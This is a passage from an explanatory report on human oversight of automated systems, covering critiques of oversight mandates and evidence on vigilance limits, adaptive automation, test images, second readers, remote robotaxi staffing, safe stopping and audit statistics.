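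Even the systems that Article 14 covers have more time to comply. An amending law postponed the deadline for uses such as border control from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 gave AI components of the EU's large border databases, including the Entry/Exit System, until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in use by August 2027.

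### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that laws like these can do harm.

1. Governments want to use algorithms in decisions where mistakes can seriously harm people.
2. To make this acceptable, they require a person to oversee the algorithm.
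3. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how accurate the algorithm is.
4. The requirement therefore gives a false sense of security, and makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that would otherwise face more resistance.
5. When something goes wrong, the overseer takes the blame instead of the agency and the developer.

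Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency adopted it.

The third step matters most. Experiments on face matching and on monitoring reliable machines support it, but some kinds of oversight work better than others. An officer who admits genuine travellers wrongly rejected by a gate corrects thousands of errors, even if the same officer misses some impostors. Green's evidence also comes largely from people who receive an algorithm's advice about a decision, so it is more relevant to a referrals officer than to an agent who helps a stopped car.

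Other researchers accept much of the evidence but think that better institutions could make oversight work. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes safeguards used in democratic government, such as collective decisions, limited terms and a duty to give reasons. These would suit an authority that reviews a system over months better than an officer checking a queue of travellers.

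In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that a supervisor needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own behaviour, and the right intentions. On this view, a mandate that meets all four conditions is not empty. The German rules cover the first two in some detail: the supervisor can stop the vehicle and need not approve a manoeuvre without adequate data. The rules do much less to ensure that a tired supervisor keeps watching carefully.

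A defender of mandates could also reply that abolishing them would not stop companies and governments from using the machines, and that a legal duty at least creates records and someone a court can question. This reply is stronger for Germany, where authorities can obtain the approval logs, than for a border where nobody measures how many impostors the gates accept. It leaves much of Green's objection unanswered, because a regulator can have a complete record of approvals without knowing how many were wrong.

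## Design measures and the evidence for them

Green wants agencies to show by experiment that human oversight works before they rely on it. Researchers have tested some measures on staff at work, including longer screening sessions for airport X-ray screeners. Only laboratory studies support others, such as handing tasks back to people, and the rules for staffing during a surge are based mostly on calculation.

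### Shorter watches and breaks

European rules let airport security officers inspect X-ray images of baggage for 20 minutes at a time, after which they must take a ten-minute break or switch to another task. The limit is meant to stop them before the vigilance decrement makes them miss too much. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) note that it probably came from general vigilance research rather than studies of X-ray screening. They tested longer screening sessions at an international airport for four months.

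One group of 22 airport screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20. Both groups found about 86% of the fake threats that the airport's software inserted into the images. In the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners were inspecting bags quickly, and in those cases they also sped up further. Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern in an earlier airport study. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

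Buser and colleagues suggest that screening sessions of 30 to 40 minutes could be acceptable if other airports get the same results. However, the screeners in the longer-session group worked in a quiet room and could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only 35 minutes. The trial is therefore better evidence for letting screeners choose when to stop than for keeping them all at the screen for an hour.

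Doctors and other specialists who read mammograms also set their own pace. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 readers who examined images from more than a million women in England. Even after examining images from 200 women, which took most readers over two hours, they detected as many cancers as at the start of a session. Meanwhile, the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

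A passport gate officer cannot slow the queue in the same way, so these results may not apply at a busy port. They do suggest that a sensible limit on the length of a watch would be shorter when more passengers are arriving. At Luton, officers worked longer watches at busy times because the colleagues who should have relieved them were needed elsewhere.

Laboratory studies of breaks have produced mixed results. In a simulated screening task, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found that performance did not decline over an hour, with or without breaks, although people who worked without breaks reported more distress. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, describes an early experiment in which an interruption after 40 minutes made people respond faster. But in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people who returned from a break were still worse at telling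 targets from harmless events than in their first ten minutes.

Breaks also take up staff time. A port needs 1.5 people to keep one screen covered if each works for 20 minutes and then rests for 10, but fewer than 1.2 if each works for an hour before a 10-minute rest. Rotation takes up less staff time because officers do other useful work between watches.

### Handing tasks back to people

Parasuraman's volunteers monitored software better when its reliability varied. **Adaptive automation** can also break up the routine of monitoring, without making a car less reliable, by returning a task to the person for a while and then taking it over again.

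Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested whether briefly returning a task to manual control improves monitoring. Participants flew a flight simulation in three half-hour sessions, and all groups caught few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, one group monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly did so. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout. After the software took over again, the first two groups caught significantly more failures.

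Returning the task only to people who monitor poorly interrupts fewer people, but a company must first identify them. Researchers can do this easily in a simulation because they create the failures themselves, but it is hard to do in a car that may go months without a failure.

A later experiment, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, also found that adaptive automation improved response times and the detection of malfunctions. Its 54 student participants supervised software that was 30%, 60% or 90% reliable, so even the best version failed far more often than a commercial driving system would. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reports that designers have little guidance on adaptive automation, and found that these systems work better when they follow the kind of etiquette human crew members use with each other.

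The main drawback is that people may do the returned task worse than the machine, and the handover itself can go wrong. A car that made its owner steer for ten minutes every hour would preserve some driving skill, but the owner could make mistakes during those ten minutes. A robotaxi has no driver to take over. The equivalent at a border would be to send a random share of gate users to a staffed desk, which would keep officers in practice with ordinary travellers but slow those travellers down.

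### Test images in airport X-ray

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Many airports therefore use **threat image projection**, in which software adds a recorded picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, then learns whether the threat was fake. In one four-month trial, about one image in 46 contained an inserted threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the technique, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

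Inserted threats may help screeners find real ones. In the 2020 simulation *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, changing how common targets were affected how readily screeners reported them. If inserted threats have the same effect at work, screeners will probably stop more bags that contain real weapons, but also more harmless bags.

But the airport trial could not measure this, because its records showed whether a screener rejected a bag but not whether the bag held anything dangerous. Riz à Porta and colleagues also point out that some inserted pictures look unrealistic. A screener who learns to spot their flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

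Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which baggage screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives, whereas screeners in the airport trial missed about 14% of inserted threats. The two tests used different staff and objects, so they are not directly comparable, but the difference is a good reason not to treat the score on inserted images as the detection rate for real weapons. Good field evidence supports using test images to monitor staff, but the evidence that they improve the detection of real threats is indirect.

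A border agency could insert mismatched photographs into the comparisons at its referral desks, which would give officers the feedback that the passport officers in Sydney lacked. A robotaxi company could send its agents recorded requests with known answers. Either measure would take staff time. At the trial airport, a screener had to re-examine every bag with an inserted threat.

### Second readers

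A second person can catch a wrong answer, but works best without seeing the first person's answer or the machine's. Each judgement should also be final, because participants in Hua and colleagues' study switched to wrong answers when they could revise their own.

The employer then needs a fixed rule for combining the judgements, and the rule determines which errors become rarer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reader misses 20% of real problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, and that their errors are independent.

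| Rule | Problems missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 20% | 5% |
| Two readers, either can flag | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two readers, both must flag | 36% | 0.25% |

The EU's two-person rule for remote biometric identification works like the last row of the table. It prevents false matches but misses more real ones. When a robotaxi is stopped beside a school bus, it is safer to let either agent keep the car waiting. A second agent might have prevented the violation in Austin, unless a poor image misled both agents.

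English breast screening uses two readers on a large scale, and each examines the mammograms independently. In the trial that supplied Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' data, some pairs of readers worked through the same cases in opposite orders so that they would not both be tired when they reached the same case. Changing the order made no difference in short sessions. The study shows that a busy service can organise independent readings, but it did not compare one reader with two, so it cannot show how many extra cancers the second reader finds.

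Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, cite research in which giving the same task to several remote workers made the combined answer more accurate. But this requires more labour. In the invented fleet of 1,000 cars and 25 agents, a second answer to every request would keep about 33 agents busy, more than the company has. If only one request in ten got a second answer, about 18 would be busy. A company could reserve second answers for questions where a mistake might injure someone.

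### Questions and displays

The agent in Austin could answer the car's question with one word. The car could instead have asked the agent to mark the stop arm on the image and state whether the arm was extended, folded or out of view. The agent would then have had to look for the arm before answering, and could have reported that the image was inadequate. The car's software could also have compared the marked spot with its own detections.

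Airport screeners already do something similar. In the four-month trial, they had 20 seconds to decide on each bag, and if they rejected it, they had to mark the suspicious object and choose a category for it. But they did not have to give evidence for clearing a bag, and the wrong answer in Austin was also a clearance. The trial did not test whether marking objects reduced mistakes, so its value for remote assistance can only be inferred. Marking would also take time. If it added five seconds to each 30-second answer, agents in the invented fleet would be busy 76% of the time instead of 66%.

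A display can also show how uncertain the machine is. Participants in a laboratory test by Mueller and colleagues used similarity scores sensibly, but the test included no machine errors for them to catch. A wrong result can still be displayed with high confidence, so this measure is useless against many silent failures.

Showing a person the machine's uncertainty also makes their answer less independent. An agent who sees that the car's software estimates an 80% chance that the bus's lights are on may simply agree. The company could hide the estimate until the agent has answered, then have the software combine that answer with its own estimate.

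Other displays use senses besides sight to help people understand a hazard. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared visual and haptic (touch-based) displays in a laboratory simulation. Eighteen students and researchers monitored a self-driving car or a drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They watched camera views on three large monitors, wore a vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of each hazard, or used both. After each trial they rated their own awareness and workload.

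| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Haptic | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

The awareness score adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their rating of the situation's demands. It was significantly higher with the vest, alone or combined with the monitors, than with the monitors alone. When Wang and colleagues examined the parts of the score separately, people rated their understanding significantly higher than with the monitors alone only when they used the combined display. Workload did not differ significantly between displays.

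These are participants' opinions of their own awareness, not measures of how many hazards they detected. A sound also announced the start of every hazard about ten seconds into each trial, so nobody had to stay alert through a long, quiet watch. The vest could only indicate hazards whose direction the system already knew. It might help a remote operator grasp a situation quickly, but it could not warn of a collision the system had failed to predict, like the one in Tempe.

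### Triage, surge staffing and smaller fleets

When agents cannot answer every request promptly, they can use triage to answer the most dangerous ones first. In the invented blackout, cars waited 17 minutes on average for an answer. If 5% of requests were urgent and agents always took those first, the urgent ones would wait about half a minute, including the time to answer, and the others would wait nearly 18 minutes. Triage therefore delays the others only slightly, but it does not shorten the queue, and about 850 of the 1,000 cars would still be stopped.

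Triage requires knowing which requests are urgent. A car that blocks an ambulance may send the same request as a car in an empty side street, so the company would need information from outside the car, such as the locations of fire stations, emergency calls from the city and a map of which car is at the front of a jam. Waymo introduced a form of triage after the San Francisco blackout but has not published results showing how well it works.

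A company can also staff for surges instead of the average day, and Daw and colleagues developed a mathematical method for this. They consider a service that seeks help before the car reaches a difficult spot. A computer simulates several ways the scene might develop and sends each to a different person, so that an answer is ready when the car arrives. Each request therefore creates a batch of tasks, and the company needs enough people to handle the whole batch at once.

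The same mathematics applies when a power cut makes many cars request help together. Suppose the work keeps 16 agents busy on average. If requests arrive singly, the number of agents needed at any moment has a standard deviation of about 4, so 24 agents would cover most peaks. If the same number of requests arrive in batches of ten, the standard deviation rises to about 9, and the company needs about 35 agents for similar cover. If a power cut stops 50 cars at once, the company needs 50 agents to answer them all immediately, however rarely power cuts happen.

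Daw and colleagues found that remote support would still need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. This result is theoretical, and testing it would require field data from real surges. Companies would also have to pay agents who have little to do on most days, or train other employees to join the pool at short notice.

If a company can't get enough people, it can run fewer cars. With 25 agents and 30-second answers, the invented pool could keep up with 1,525 cars that each request help after 30 minutes of driving, but only 175 if they request it after 3 minutes. An operator could calculate such a limit for each kind of emergency and keep cars out of the area when staffing falls short. It has to act early, because cars already inside may need help to leave. Even then, some cars may get stuck, as at least two of Waymo's did in the November 2026 floods.

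### When a machine can safely stop

If a machine can reach a safe state by itself, its human overseers do not need to respond promptly. Staff shortages then cause delays instead of injuries, provided that stopping is safe.

| Machine | Effect of stopping | When it becomes harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Signals hold the trains behind | Fire or smoke on board |
| Driverless lorry | Safe if it can leave the carriageway | No hard shoulder or exit nearby |
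| Robotaxi | Often blocks a traffic lane | An ambulance or other robotaxis need the lane |
| Passport gate | Travellers go to a staffed desk | The hall becomes dangerously crowded |
| Airliner | Cannot stop in flight | A lone pilot is incapacitated |

A robotaxi differs from a metro train mainly in its surroundings. It shares the road with drivers who may not expect it to stop, as the rear-end collisions in Wuhan showed. Hundreds of robotaxis stopping at once can also block traffic across a district, although a single stopped car is usually only a nuisance.

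Even a planned stop involves this trade-off. A passenger interviewed in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) accepted that waiting too long at a pick-up point could block a main road, but complained that the car sometimes left when a customer was only a second or two late.

A robotaxi's safe state should therefore include getting out of the way. The software could look for a parking space or side street before the car gets stuck at an intersection. This is harder than braking, and moving while uncertain has its own risks. The car in Austin was right to stay put because children were boarding the bus, but a car in front of a fire station should move if it can do so safely.

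For an airliner, the closest equivalent would be a system that could land without the pilot. Until regulators accept one, the second pilot remains the safeguard.

### Random audits of accepted cases

Measures against overload do not help with silent failures. An auditor can find these by checking accepted cases, but the sample has to be random. If officers pick the travellers who look suspicious, the results will not show how often the gate is wrong overall.

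A clean audit gives an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose an auditor checks n random acceptances and finds no errors.

1. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%.
3. For a small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3.
4. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n.

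After 3,000 clean checks, the upper bound on the rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be far lower, but the audit cannot show that.

Because impostors are rare, 3,000 clean checks are weak evidence that a gate works. In the invented example at the start, 1 traveller in 1,000 was an impostor. A gate that let everyone through would be wrong in 1 acceptance in 1,000, so 3,000 clean checks would only just rule out a gate that stopped no impostors. The gate in that example caught 80% of impostors, and about 1 in 5,000 of its acceptances was wrong. An audit of 3,000 acceptances would have a 55% chance of finding no errors. To support a limit of 1 in 5,000, the auditor would need 15,000 clean checks, which would take 250 hours at a minute each.

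The calculation also assumes that auditors never make mistakes. If they missed 14% of impostors, as the officers in Sydney did, 3,000 apparently clean checks would support a limit of only about 1 in 860.

Planted impostors test the gate itself much more efficiently. If 300 authorised testers try to use other people's passports and the gate rejects them all, the same rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of such impostors it accepts. The testers should resemble the passport photographs, as careful impostors would. The undercover baggage operation used the same principle. Random audits are still useful because they can reveal problems the testers did not think to imitate.

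Breast screening programmes can also look for missed cancers among women diagnosed later. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 8,761 women whose cancer was detected at screening and another 2,046 whose cancer was found through symptoms within three years. Some of the later cancers may have developed after the screening, so they were not necessarily all missed. A border agency, by contrast, may never hear again of an impostor it let through.

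### Independent sensors and incident reports

A second sensor can detect a silent failure immediately if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose two systems each miss 1 hazard in 100. If their failures are unrelated, they both miss the same hazard 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's misses have a shared cause, such as fog or a broken wire, this rises to about 1 in 900. Adding a second copy of the same camera may therefore help less than adding a different kind of sensor.

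Yokohama's reverse-running detector was not an independent check, because it depended on the wire that broke. The Volvo's own emergency braking would have been a more independent check in Tempe, but the evidence that it would have helped comes only from a simulation and a closed-course test. A second system also adds false alarms, and designers have to decide which system has priority when the two give conflicting commands.

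Incident reports have led regulators to defects in vehicles already on the road, including the Waymo software that drove cars past stopped school buses. But the reports depend on someone noticing, so a regulator that only counts them could wrongly conclude that a city has the least safe cars because its cameras record the most incidents.

Reports work better when they include near misses and the distance travelled, so that a regulator can calculate rates and act before anyone is hurt. Someone also has to read the data in time. The train in Yokohama recorded the loss of a signal more than half an hour before the crash, but the record did not trigger an alarm in the control room.
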